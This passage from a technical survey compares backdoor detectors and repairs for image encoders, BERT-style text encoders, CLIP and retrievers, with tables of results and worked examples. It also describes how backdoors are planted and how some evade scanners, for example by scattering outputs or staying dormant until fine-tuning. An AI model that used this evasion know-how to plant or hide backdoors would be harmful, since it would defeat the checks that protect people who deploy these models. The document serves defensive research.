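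The decoder needs unlabelled images but no knowledge of the trigger. On five attacks, including CTRL and the patch attack BadEncoder, DeDe's AUROC was between 91% and 100% when the decoder trained on the dataset used to implant the backdoor, and between 80% and 100% when it trained on STL-10 images instead. The 91% for CTRL is somewhat higher than a defender should expect. Hou and colleagues adjusted the training for that attack by adding noise images and showing the decoder more of each picture, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know to do this.

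*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires no training. It divides the incoming image into 256 patches, blanks them out one after another in random order, and encodes each version. A clean image's embedding changes gradually, while a triggered image's embedding barely changes until too little of the trigger remains for it to work, then jumps. BackdoorIDS clusters the sequence of embeddings and flags the image if there is more than one cluster.

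They compared it with DeDe on four attacks, testing one of the attacks on two versions of CLIP. The DRUPE attack hides triggered embeddings among clean ones, and BadVision targets the image encoders inside language models that accept pictures.

| Backdoor | DeDe: triggered flagged | DeDe: clean flagged | BackdoorIDS: triggered flagged | BackdoorIDS: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 89.0% | 18.5% | 95.8% | 17.4% |
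| DRUPE | 69.9% | 20.9% | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 70.2% | 25.3% | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 55.1% | 28.0% | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision | 7.0% | 29.7% | 97.0% | 23.8% |

BackdoorIDS catches more triggered images, especially on large encoders, but both methods raise too many false alarms for most uses. In a stream of 1,000 images, 50 of them triggered, the figures for BadCLIP on the vision transformer mean 48 correct alarms and about 245 false ones. Huang and colleagues report that a different setting, which seems more usable, brings false alarms close to zero while still catching more triggered images than existing methods.

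*TrojanDec* (2025) reports far lower errors without needing clean data. On encoders trained on ImageNet and on CLIP, it wrongly flagged 0.1% to 3.2% of clean images and missed at most 1.2% of triggered ones. Huang and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison, so it's unclear how well it would work against attacks like BadVision.

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents CLIPGuard, which searches for the part of an image that contains the trigger. It is designed for users who can see CLIP's embeddings but not its weights. CLIPGuard divides the image into a grid, covers one cell at a time, and measures how far the embedding moves. A segmentation model then outlines the regions in the most sensitive cells. CLIPGuard fills each region with plausible background and checks how far this moves the embedding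 and how much it weakens the match with the top captions. If the combined score is high enough, the filled-in version replaces the original.

On STL-10, CLIPGuard cut the average success rate of four older attacks from 98.4% to 3.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 84.0%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it cut the success rate of untargeted attacks from 81.6% to 4.4%. It works on untargeted attacks because it doesn't assume that triggered images have similar embeddings. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't report how often CLIPGuard alters a clean image, but the six-point loss of accuracy suggests that it isn't rare. The threshold for a sensitive cell also has to be tuned for each dataset.

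All four methods run while the system is in use. They can stop a triggered image, but a defender deciding whether to install an encoder has no triggered images to run them on.

### How DECREE scores in later comparisons

The BackdoorIDS and CLIPGuard evaluations do not include DECREE, but Hou and colleagues ran it, as did papers introducing some newer attacks. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), which introduced BadVision, applied it to two large encoders, CLIP and EVA. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, applied it to a backdoor that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the encoder.

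| Source | Backdoor | DECREE's result |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | BadEncoder; a caption-target attack on CLIP | Detected both |
| Hou and colleagues | DRUPE, CTRL, BadCLIP | Detected none |
| *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* | BadEncoder on CLIP and EVA | Detected, all scores below 0.1 |
| *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* | BadVision on CLIP and EVA | Missed, scores 0.220 and 0.498 |
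| *IPBA* | Imperceptible triggers | Missed, all scores above 0.1 |
| Jin and colleagues | Dormant backdoor, five encoders before fine-tuning and five after | Detected 0 of 10 |

Researchers who propose an attack have a reason to choose backdoors that beat the defences they test, so DECREE's misses are weak evidence of how often it would fail on checkpoints in general. The table supports DECREE's original results on BadEncoder, which two other groups reproduced. It also shows that DECREE can miss a backdoor even when the trigger is a patch, as it did with DRUPE. A low score is therefore good evidence of a backdoor, but a high score rules out only the kind that DECREE was built to find.

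*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) is the strongest recent scanner for whole checkpoints, but it works only on CLIP. It covers prompt-tuned versions of the model and searches for a faint change over the whole image, using unlabelled pictures from outside the task. With 1,000 such pictures, it detected 94% of backdoored models. Jin and colleagues adapted it to their dormant backdoor, and it flagged all five of their CLIP models. This result isn't directly comparable with their DECREE tests, which used ResNet-50 encoders. On the same attack, DeDe was close to chance and rejected 79% to 89% of clean images.

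*CLIP-Inspector* needs a list of candidate classes. An open-ended image search has no such list, so DECREE remains useful there despite its blind spots. However, DECREE can't be applied directly to text. Feng and colleagues exclude triggers made of words because an optimiser can't change a word in small steps as it can a pixel.

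## Recovering a trigger from a text encoder

A text encoder splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed vector for each one, called its word embedding. In a trigger search, the gradient shows which way to move that vector, but there is rarely another token nearby in that direction. The search has to jump to a more distant token, and the gradient at the starting point is unreliable for predicting the effect of such a large change.

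Trying every possible token sequence works only for very short triggers. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 30,000 one-token triggers, 900 million two-token triggers and 27 trillion three-token triggers.

### Blending words until one is left

PICCOLO and DBS, two scanners for text classifiers from 2022, search over blends of words. In both, as *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) explains, the unknown trigger word is a set of weights over the whole vocabulary. The scanner can give each word $w$ an adjustable score $z_w$, turn the scores into probabilities, and use those to average the word embeddings $e_w$:

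$$p_w=\frac{\exp(z_w/T)}{\sum_v \exp(z_v/T)},\qquad e=\sum_w p_w e_w$$

The blend $e$ changes smoothly with the scores, so the scanner can optimize them with gradient descent. It inserts $e$ into sample sentences and adjusts the scores until the classifier gives the target label. Lowering the temperature $T$ concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring word.

Here is an invented vocabulary of four words, in which "kindly" is the trigger:

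| Word | Word embedding | Score | Probability, T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kindly | (2, 2) | 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| river | (4, 0) | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| stone | (0, 4) | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| often | (−2, −2) | 0.0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The blend is (1.85, 1.52) at the highest temperature and (2.01, 1.99) at the lowest, almost exactly the vector for "kindly". But an equal mix of "river" and "stone" also averages to (2, 2), so it triggers the backdoor and the search appears to have succeeded. Sharpening then reduces the mix to one of the two words, and neither triggers the backdoor alone.

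DBS steers its search towards real tokens by adjusting the temperature as it runs, according to *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024). PICCOLO searches for whole words instead of tokens, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words it finds. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, describes tests of PICCOLO on 3,839 models and of DBS on 1,704.

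Triggers seem to be harder to recover from newer models. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports that, on versions of Qwen3 and Flan-T5, PICCOLO recovered the trigger in at most 6 of 30 cases in any setting. The comparison left out the trigger "mb" because PICCOLO can only find words on a fixed list, which didn't include it. Both scanners also need a target class, so neither works on an encoder as it stands.

### Searching for the output instead of the word

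*LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) abandons the search for the trigger word. It targets backdoors that an attacker plants in a general-purpose language model without knowing how the model will be used. The attacker picks an output vector in advance and trains the model to produce it whenever the trigger appears. Attackers usually plant several triggers, each with its own vector, so that at least one is likely to fall in a class useful to them in the eventual task. POR, NeuBA and BToP, the attacks in the paper's tests, all work this way.

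In a BERT model with a POR backdoor, inserting a trigger moved the model's output for a sentence much further than inserting any of 200 other words. Different sentences with the same trigger also had nearly the same output, much as triggered images did in Feng and colleagues' measurements for DECREE. LMSanitator searches for an input with both effects.

It runs two frozen copies of the suspect model. One copy reads a plain sentence and gives the output $F_{\text{aux}}$. The other reads the same sentence with seven adjustable word embeddings inserted at a random position, and gives $F_{\text{tar}}$. These embeddings don't have to belong to real words, so the optimiser can move them freely. It minimises

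$$\lambda_D\mathcal L_D+\lambda_{div}\mathcal L_{div}+\lambda_P\mathcal L_P$$

$\mathcal L_D$ is the negative mean squared distance between $F_{\text{tar}}$ and $F_{\text{aux}}$, so minimising it pushes the output away from normal. $\mathcal L_{div}$ takes the negative entropy of each output coordinate's values across the batch. The entropy is highest when every sentence gives the same value, so minimising $\mathcal L_{div}$ makes the outputs for different sentences alike. With 32 sentences, the maximum entropy is ln 32 ≈ 3.466, and LMSanitator requires about 3.446 by default, so the outputs must be nearly identical.

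$\mathcal L_P$ discourages the search from returning to vectors it has already found. (The printed formula uses the largest distance to a known vector, which pushes the search away from the farthest one. The nearest would make more sense.)

A single search often fails. For one backdoor in RoBERTa-large, only about one in 20 attempts succeeded. LMSanitator therefore restarts the search 30 times from different word embeddings. It starts with large steps because most of the loss surface is flat, then divides the step size by 100 when the gradient becomes steep.

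Some candidates are false, so LMSanitator discards any whose inserted embeddings lie outside the range of values in the model's real word embeddings. It also discards those that change the output without making the outputs for different sentences alike, because clean models produce such candidates too. If any candidate remains, LMSanitator reports a backdoor.

Wei and colleagues tested it on 960 models, half of them clean. Adding up their results for each kind of model gives:

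| Model | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 8 of 120 | 27 of 120 |
| RoBERTa-base | 13 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| BERT-large | 8 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
| BERT-base | 0 of 120 | 5 of 120 |

Overall accuracy is 92.8%, with a false-alarm rate of 6% and a miss rate of 8%. Two-thirds of the misses come from RoBERTa-large. Wei and colleagues tuned the thresholds separately for each architecture, using five backdoored models they had built for it. A defender would have to do the same for a new kind of encoder.

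A longer search, with 1,000 restarts, found 239 of the 252 vectors planted in 42 models of 12 types. It also found unplanted vectors, which proved to be combinations of planted ones. For example, inserting "qt" and "pt" together gave an output close to one of these extra vectors. Wei and colleagues then scanned two models that the NeuBA team had published on Hugging Face, each with six backdoors, and found 11 of the 12. The 30-restart scan took between 6 and 44 minutes on one graphics card, and the longer search took between 3 and 24 hours.

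### Watching for the vector at run time

A defender who still wants to use the model can check each output against the recovered vectors. LMSanitator compares only the signs of the coordinates. For a 768-coordinate output, it raises an alarm when more than 80% of the signs (at least 615) match those of a recovered vector. It then deletes words from the input, first one at a time and then in longer runs, until the output no longer matches, and passes on the remaining text.

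The check added between 7% and 20% to the running time. Across 72 combinations of model, attack and task, it cut the attack success rate to below 5% in 50 cases and below 1% in 40. These are best-case figures, because Wei and colleagues gave the monitor every planted vector, including those the search had missed.

### Why PICCOLO rarely converges here

PICCOLO works only on classifiers, so Wei and colleagues attached a four-way news classifier to each of 12 encoders, planted six POR backdoors in each, and ran PICCOLO five times per class. It converged in 8 of the 240 runs and found only adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a model whether or not it has a backdoor. It never found a real trigger. LMSanitator found at least one planted vector in all 12 encoders, using 20 restarts per encoder.

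In plots of PICCOLO's loss around a correct trigger, the basin is fairly wide for an ordinary classifier backdoor but narrow and surrounded by peaks for a POR backdoor. This may be why a search that starts outside the basin seldom finds a POR trigger. PICCOLO also puts extra word-encoding layers in front of the model, which makes the optimisation harder, and it has to end on a word in its vocabulary. LMSanitator changes the embeddings directly and can end on one that matches no word.

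The comparison slightly disadvantages PICCOLO because Wei and colleagues switched off its sensitivity check, which assumes the backdoor is in the classifier. They left out DBS on the reasonable but untested argument that it searches in much the same way as PICCOLO and that sharpening can't help a search that never reaches the right area.

### Searching for the words after all

LMSanitator's monitor relies on the model's weights staying fixed. Wei and colleagues designed it for prompt-tuning, which trains a few extra parameters for each task and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, which also changes the outputs for triggered sentences. In their plots, triggered outputs were far from the planted vector after ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples but stayed close to it after prompt-tuning. A stored list of signs may therefore match nothing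 after ordinary fine-tuning, even though the trigger still works.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, therefore went back to the input. Fine-tuning moves the vector, but the trigger "cf" is still "cf". They measured mean cosine similarities in a clean and a backdoored BERT:

| | Two clean sentences | Two sentences with the trigger | The same sentence with and without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
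| Clean model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Backdoored model | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

(The 0.64 is also a reason to distrust one of Wei and colleagues' calculations. They put the chance of a false alarm from the sign check at about 1 in 10⁶⁶, treating each sign as a coin toss. Coin tosses would give clean sentences a similarity near zero.)

Patronus looks for eight triggers at once. It makes one group of clean sentences and one group for each candidate trigger, then minimises

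$$\mathcal L=\sum_i\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ is the output for sentence $i$, scaled to length 1, and $P(i)$ contains the other sentences in its group. This is InfoNCE with groups in place of matching pairs. The loss is low when each candidate pulls its own sentences together and away from all the other groups.

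Patronus chooses replacement words using a linear estimate of the change in loss. If the current candidate is $t$ and the gradient of the loss at its embedding is $g$, replacing $t$ with $w$ should change the loss by about $(e_w-e_t)\cdot g$. In the toy vocabulary, if $t$ is "often" and $g$ is (−0.5, −0.4), the estimate is −3.6 for "kindly", −3.8 for "river" and −3.4 for "stone". The lowest estimate is for "river", which is the wrong word. Patronus guards against such errors by computing the real loss for the five most promising words for each trigger and keeping the best three combinations.

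The method has one mode for single tokens and another for whole words from a list of 7,000. A candidate counts as a trigger if it lowers a sentence's similarity to its original below 0.4 and raises the similarity between different sentences above 0.9.

Patronus detected 435 of 436 backdoored models across eight model families. Zhao and colleagues report its recall as 98.3%, but that is the average for the worst family, DeBERTa. Patronus raised no false alarms on 15 clean models, but that sample is too small to tell us much about its false-alarm rate. A scanner with LMSanitator's rate of 6% would also have about a 40% chance of raising none.

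Recovering every trigger is harder than finding one. In a separate test on 180 backdoored models, Patronus recovered 99% to 100% of single-token triggers but only 77% to 86% of whole-word triggers, which the tokenizer splits into several tokens. A version of LMSanitator, whose search Zhao and colleagues had rebuilt to work on real tokens, recovered 90% to 93% of single-token triggers and 61% to 76% of whole-word triggers. Patronus took between 24 minutes and about an hour per model.

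These figures understate how much the choice of mode matters. When Zhao and colleagues searched for tokens in models with whole-word triggers, or for whole words in models with token triggers, Patronus caught only some of the NeuBA backdoors and missed the POR ones, so a defender has to run both modes.

### Filtering and repair with recovered triggers

The simplest way to use a recovered trigger is to block inputs that contain it. This works only for triggers that the search found, and it also blocks harmless inputs if the trigger is an ordinary word. Blocking "author", the trigger in Xu and colleagues' retriever, would reject 3% of the questions in MuSiQue.

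Patronus can also repair the model. Its more general method needs no labels. Starting from the backdoored weights $\theta_0$, it trains new weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_{x,t}\lVert M(x\oplus t;\theta)-M(x;\theta)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_x\lVert M(x;\theta)-M(x;\theta_0)\rVert^2$$

where $M$ gives the output vector and $x\oplus t$ is the sentence $x$ with trigger $t$ inserted. The left-hand term teaches the model to ignore the triggers, and the right-hand term keeps clean sentences where they were. For a BERT model this took three passes over the data, at five and a half minutes each.

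Zhao and colleagues also tried this on bge-large-en-v1.5, a sentence-embedding model, which makes it the most relevant test for repairing retrievers. They planted a POR backdoor, repaired the model, then fine-tuned it for ten classification tasks. The attack success rate, averaged over those tasks, was 96.0% without the repair and 11.9% with it, compared with 11.3% for a model that never had a backdoor. That baseline isn't zero because an extra word sometimes changes a classifier's answer even without a backdoor. Accuracy hardly changed on most tasks, but it fell from 58.0% to 53.5% on SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five grades.

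None of the ten tasks was search. A small shift in an embedding can leave a classifier's prediction unchanged but still reorder the top five documents in a search. If a team uses the repaired encoder directly, there is also no later fine-tuning that might correct the shift.

Zhao and colleagues' other repair adds triggers to labelled training data and trains the classifier to label it correctly. Attack success on BERT was often slightly lower with this repair, but plots show that triggered sentences still formed their own clusters. This doesn't harm a classifier that has learned to label both clusters correctly, but in a retriever it would leave triggered queries in the wrong part of the embedding space.

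### Text encoders in CLIP and its relatives

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a backdoor scanner for the text encoders of CLIP and similar models. The encoder produces a vector for every token, and AMDET relies on the fact that a trigger makes the vectors in a sentence alike, with a mean cosine similarity of around 0.8. This happens because most tokens in a clean model attend chiefly to the start-of-text marker, while in a backdoored model that attention shifts to the trigger, which then outweighs the other words.

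AMDET inserts one adjustable embedding $v$ after the opening marker and minimises the sum of three terms. These reward similarity between the token vectors within a sentence, distance from the sentence's original embedding, and disagreement with an "anchor" model. The anchor is a related model that the defender believes is clean, such as OpenAI's official CLIP. Without it, AMDET detected no backdoored models.

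Even OpenAI's clean CLIP contains something like a trigger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found an embedding that makes the encoder ignore the rest of the text. When they passed it to an image generator, different descriptions all produced nearly the same picture. They call this a "natural backdoor feature" and compare it to the universal perturbations that can fool image classifiers. The search isn't restricted to real tokens, so nobody could type the embedding as a word, but a scanner could still mistake it for an implanted trigger.

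AMDET tries to distinguish real triggers from natural features by the shape of the loss around $v$. An attacker has trained the model to behave consistently near a real trigger, so the loss there should form a smooth bowl, while the loss around a natural feature should be more irregular. AMDET computes the loss on a small two-dimensional grid and reports a backdoor only if at least 80% of the curvature values are positive. It also requires the token vectors to be alike in 99% of test sentences, and 95% of sentences to have a negative cosine similarity to their originals.

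The test set had 1,800 backdoored encoders, with triggers of 1 to 15 tokens, and 1,800 clean ones. The last column below isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other two if each row has as many clean models as backdoored ones.

| Encoder | Backdoor's target | Precision | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Text | 87.3% | 91.7% | 13% |
| CLIP | Image | 87.7% | 90.7% | 13% |
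| LongCLIP | Text | 88.3% | 98.0% | 13% |
| LongCLIP | Image | 87.9% | 94.7% | 13% |
| SigLIP | Text | 100% | 79.7% | 0% |
| SigLIP | Image | 100% | 78.7% | 0% |

The average F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, is 89.9%. A scan takes five or six minutes and needs 4,000 sentences.

The false alarms are a serious problem for anyone screening a model hub. If 10 of 1,000 CLIP checkpoints had backdoors, AMDET would catch about 9 of them and flag about 130 clean ones. The false-alarm rate may be even higher, because AMDET's precision was 75.7% in a separate set of tests on CLIP. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, that means it flagged nearly a third of the clean ones. Requiring 90% positive curvature instead of 80% raised precision only to 78.4% and lowered detection from 97.3% to 90.1%. The curvature test evidently doesn't remove all the natural features.

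### What carries over to a search model

If a team downloads a retriever and uses it unchanged, the planted vectors stay where the attacker put them. The argument against stored vectors in the Patronus paper then doesn't apply, and LMSanitator's run-time check could work until someone fine-tunes the model.

LMSanitator's thresholds would need replacing for sentence encoders. These encoders usually output one token's vector or the average of all of them, and many then scale the result to length 1. The mean squared distance between two such scaled vectors with $d$ coordinates is $(2-2\cos)/d$, which is at most $4/d$, or about 0.004 for 1,024 coordinates. LMSanitator's default setting accepts a candidate only if the distance is above 0.1, so it would report every encoder of this kind as clean, backdoored or not. The defender could avoid this by running the search on the output before scaling,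 but would still need clean models of the same type to set a new threshold.

Averaging could also weaken AMDET's signal, because a trigger token with a very large vector could dominate the average while the other tokens' vectors still differed from one another. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens.

When queries and documents have separate encoders, the defender should scan both, with realistic text for each. If each scan has a 6% false alarm rate, about 12% of clean retrievers would fail at least one. The scans may still miss some backdoors that depend on how the two encoders work together. For example, Li, Lin and colleagues built a code retriever that favours snippets with a rare name only when the request contains "file". A small shift in each encoder might be enough to raise the score of that pairing without causing a collapse that a scanner could find in either one.

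Common words are less of an obstacle than they might appear. LMSanitator detected at least 93% of models whose triggers were phrases made of frequent words. On RoBERTa-large it did worse with rare words, at 77%, perhaps because their embeddings lie at the edge of the space and the search takes longer to reach them. (Frequent words alone didn't make working triggers in these tests, which is why Wei and colleagues used phrases. Xu and colleagues' "author" backdoor shows that a single ordinary word can work in a retriever.)

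The greater difficulty with ordinary words is that many of them legitimately affect the model's output. Li, Yang and colleagues describe this problem in sentiment classifiers, where a search for words that make negative reviews look positive returns "fabulous" and "magnificent" ahead of the real trigger. Penalizing features that naturally belong to the target class moved the trigger "seriously" from 830th place to second. A retriever has no target class from which to learn such a penalty. Adding "cathedral" to a short question should move its embedding a long way, so a word-based scan of a clean retriever would probably return strong topic words.

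Grammatical errors are even harder to recover, because there is no fixed word to find. *CLIBE* (2024) makes the same point about triggers based on sentence structure. PICCOLO and DBS had each detected one such backdoor in their original tests, but their success depends heavily on which clean sentences the defender uses. For triggers based on writing style, there may be no phrase that recurs often enough to stand in for the real trigger. Zhao and colleagues reply that style can be detected: sentences rewritten in a biblical style had a mean similarity of 0.99, against 0.88 for ordinary ones. But BaD-DPR, the retriever that responds to grammatical errors, needs much smaller changes to the text than a biblical rewrite. LMSanitator doesn't need to recover the words, so it might still find such a backdoor if the errors give every query nearly the same embedding. However, BaD-DPR's planted passages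 reached the top five for only about half of the triggered queries on SQuAD, so the errors may not have that strong an effect.

All three encoder scanners rely on triggered sentences, or the tokens within them, becoming alike. When Wei and colleagues trained the POR attack's backdoor to scatter its outputs, LMSanitator's detection rate fell from 100% to 3%, while the attack success rate fell to 41%. They find this somewhat reassuring because the attacker loses control over which label comes out. In a retriever, that loss matters much less to an untargeted attacker, who only wants useful passages to disappear and doesn't care where the query goes. The defender can still measure how far a word moves the output, but LMSanitator discards candidates that show only this because clean models produce them too.

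None of these groups tested their scanner on a collection of clean and backdoored sentence-embedding models and reported how many it classified correctly, and no one else appears to have published such a test. The bge experiment comes closest, but it measured repair rather than detection. Xu and colleagues optimised trainable embeddings at the start of queries to a backdoored retriever, but they used the result to score queries rather than to judge whether the model was backdoored.

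## Looking for outliers in the embeddings

When the trigger is a grammatical error, there may be no word for a scanner to recover. A defender whose data may already contain poisoned examples can skip the trigger search, encode all the data and look for outliers among the vectors. The data might be the training set, the indexed documents or a query log. This method works only if some poisoned examples are present, so it can't detect a backdoor in a checkpoint from clean test data alone.

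The standard tools, spectral signatures and activation clustering, date from 2018. Both were designed to clean a classifier's training set, and they process one class at a time.

### How the two methods work

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a classifier on the suspect data and collect the vector $r_i$ that a late layer produces for each example in a class. They subtract the class average $\bar r$ from every vector, then find the unit vector $v$ along which the centred vectors vary most (the top right singular vector of the matrix that has them as rows). An example's score is its squared projection onto that direction:

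$$\tau_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

If the defender thinks that at most $n$ examples in the class are poisoned, the method removes the $1.5n$ with the highest scores and trains a new classifier on the rest.

A small group far from the others adds a lot of variation in its own direction. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned pictures of cars to the class "cat", the largest singular value, which measures the spread along $v$, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

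They tested the method on CIFAR-10, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. In 9 of the 16 runs in their main results, it removed every poisoned image. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, close to the 1.2% for a clean model.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that takes the last hidden layer's vectors for a class and reduces them to about ten dimensions. It then splits them into two clusters with k-means, which puts each point in the cluster with the nearest centre. With 10% of the data poisoned, the method separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy. It made no mistakes on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up signature.

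K-means returns two clusters whether or not a class is poisoned, so the defender still has to decide if the smaller one is suspicious. One clue is its size. In most of the poisoned classes, the smaller cluster held about the same share of the data as the poison, while clean classes split anywhere from nearly 50/50 to 70/30. Another clue is the silhouette score, which is higher when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the other. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so the two ranges overlap slightly.

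Chen and colleagues got the best results by retraining the classifier without the suspicious cluster, then using it to label the removed examples. The retrained classifier tends to assign poisoned examples to their original class. An embedding model doesn't assign classes, so this check can't be used on a retriever.

### One success and one failure by hand

The table shows two invented sets of ten vectors. Both sets have an average of zero, so they don't need to be centred.

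| One class of a classifier | Score | Queries to a retriever | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned: (4, 0), (4, 0) | 16 | Clean, about medicine: (−1, 4), (1, 4) | 16 |
| Clean: (−3, 0) | 9 | Other clean: (−1, −2) | 4 |
| Clean: (−1, −2), (−1, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, 2) | 1 | Other clean: (−2, −1), (0, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean: (0, −1), (0, 1) | 0 | Triggered: (3, −1), (3, −1) | 1 |
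| | | Other clean: (−1, 0) | 0 |

In the classifier, the squared horizontal coordinates sum to 46, the squared vertical coordinates sum to 12, and the products of the two coordinates sum to zero. The direction of greatest variation is therefore exactly horizontal, and each example's score is its horizontal coordinate squared. A defender who expects up to two poisoned examples removes three examples, in this case the two poisoned ones and the clean one at (−3, 0), which is a good result. K-means also works, putting the two poisoned examples in one cluster and the eight clean ones in the other.

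For the queries, the sums are 28 horizontally and 42 vertically, so the leading direction is vertical. The defender removes both medical queries and the one at (−1, −2), but keeps both triggered queries. K-means also isolates the medical pair. The triggered queries form a tight group well away from most of the others, but the medical queries are further out.

Using more than one direction helps a little. If the defender adds the squared projections onto both directions, the triggered queries score 10, above the non-medical clean queries (at most 5) but still below the medical ones (17).

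### What the class label was doing

Both methods assume that poisoned and clean examples with the same label form separate groups, and that the clean ones differ less among themselves. Chen and colleagues explain that this often holds in a classifier because poisoned images still look like their original class, which the model has learned to distinguish from the target class. The model also has no reason to learn the differences between clean images that share a label.

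They checked this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class. Activation clustering still separated the poison almost perfectly, and the three digits stayed close together. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets", and spectral signatures removed every poisoned image they had added to the merged class.

A retriever's training makes this assumption less likely to hold. InfoNCE pushes apart the embeddings in pairs that don't match, so the model learns to separate medicine from law, and one medical question from another. The defender could group the data by topic and then scan each group, but a tight cluster of triggered queries might be grouped as its own topic, with no clean queries to compare against.

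Tran and colleagues' theory shows another cost of losing the classes. They prove that the method can separate the two groups if their averages $\mu_D$ (clean) and $\mu_W$ (poisoned) are far enough apart:

$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data, and neither group's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If an attacker adds 250 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class, they make up 4.8% of that class, and the theorem requires a gap of about 11σ. The same images make up only 0.5% of the whole dataset, which raises the required gap to about 35σ, and σ is also larger because the data cover every class. The method can work with smaller gaps than the theorem requires, but pooling the classes makes detection harder by lowering $\varepsilon$ and raising σ.

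Even with class labels, poisoned and clean images don't always separate. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures on classes with 100 poisoned images each, in which the defender knew which class to check. The method flagged the 135 images with the highest scores, about 15% of the class, but in most cases none of them was poisoned. A random selection would have caught about 15 poisoned images, so the poisoned images must have been nearer the middle than the average clean one.

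The usual settings may also be poor. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tried 28 settings on nine attacks against models that summarise code. The common choice of ten directions and a removal rate 1.5 times the poisoning rate was not the best for six of the nine attacks. When 1% of the data was poisoned, attack success after cleaning averaged 97.8% with one to three directions and 10.8% with ten or more. This fits the example above, where a small poisoned group doesn't determine the leading direction. At higher poisoning rates, the number of directions made no clear difference. Le and colleagues found the best settings by retraining the model and measuring the attack. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this.

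### The same backdoors with and without labels

Li, Pang and colleagues designed their 2023 study to isolate the effect of contrastive training. They poisoned 1% of the training images, then trained one set of models using labels and another with three contrastive methods (SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo). They adjusted the length of training so that both sets had similar accuracy on clean images. The triggers were a small patch, a change to certain frequencies in the image, and a pattern that a neural network adapts to each image.

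In supervised training, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than on clean images, in some cases almost to zero within a few epochs, because a trigger is easier to learn than the appearance of a truck. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at about the same rate.

Li, Pang and colleagues defined an entanglement ratio to measure how far the embeddings overlap. They took 800 images from each class and 800 poisoned images, which they treated as an extra class. They then found the nearest neighbours in this pool for each of 1,000 other clean images from the target class. The ratio for a class is the share of these neighbours that belong to it.

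For MoCo on CIFAR-100, the poisoned images made up about 31% of the neighbours, roughly the same share as the target class. With 101 groups of equal size, chance would give about 1%. In the models trained with labels, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbours than images from any other wrong class.

They argue this is because a contrastive backdoor has no label to connect the trigger to the target class. The model has to learn the connection from images that contain both the trigger and the target object, so it needs to recognise both. When they made the trigger much stronger, it drowned out the object and the attack stopped working. In models trained with labels, a stronger trigger did not weaken the attack.

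The overlap weakened defences of several kinds. These results are for CIFAR-10, and the contrastive models used SimCLR where the paper names the method.

| Defence | Measure | Trained with labels | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates images whose loss falls fastest | Poisoned images caught when isolating 1% of the data | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| SCAn, which tests whether a class is a mixture of two groups; frequency trigger | Poisoned images caught at 1% false alarms | 66.5% | 28.0% |
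| SCAn, patch trigger | Same | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| Neural Cleanse, frequency trigger | Anomaly index (flags above 2) | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| Neural Cleanse, patch trigger | Same | 4.57 | 1.09 |
| STRIP, which checks whether a prediction survives blending in other images; frequency trigger | Triggered images caught at 1% false alarms | Not given | 1.1% |
| Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate; frequency trigger | Neurons removed to stop the backdoor | About 240 | Almost all |

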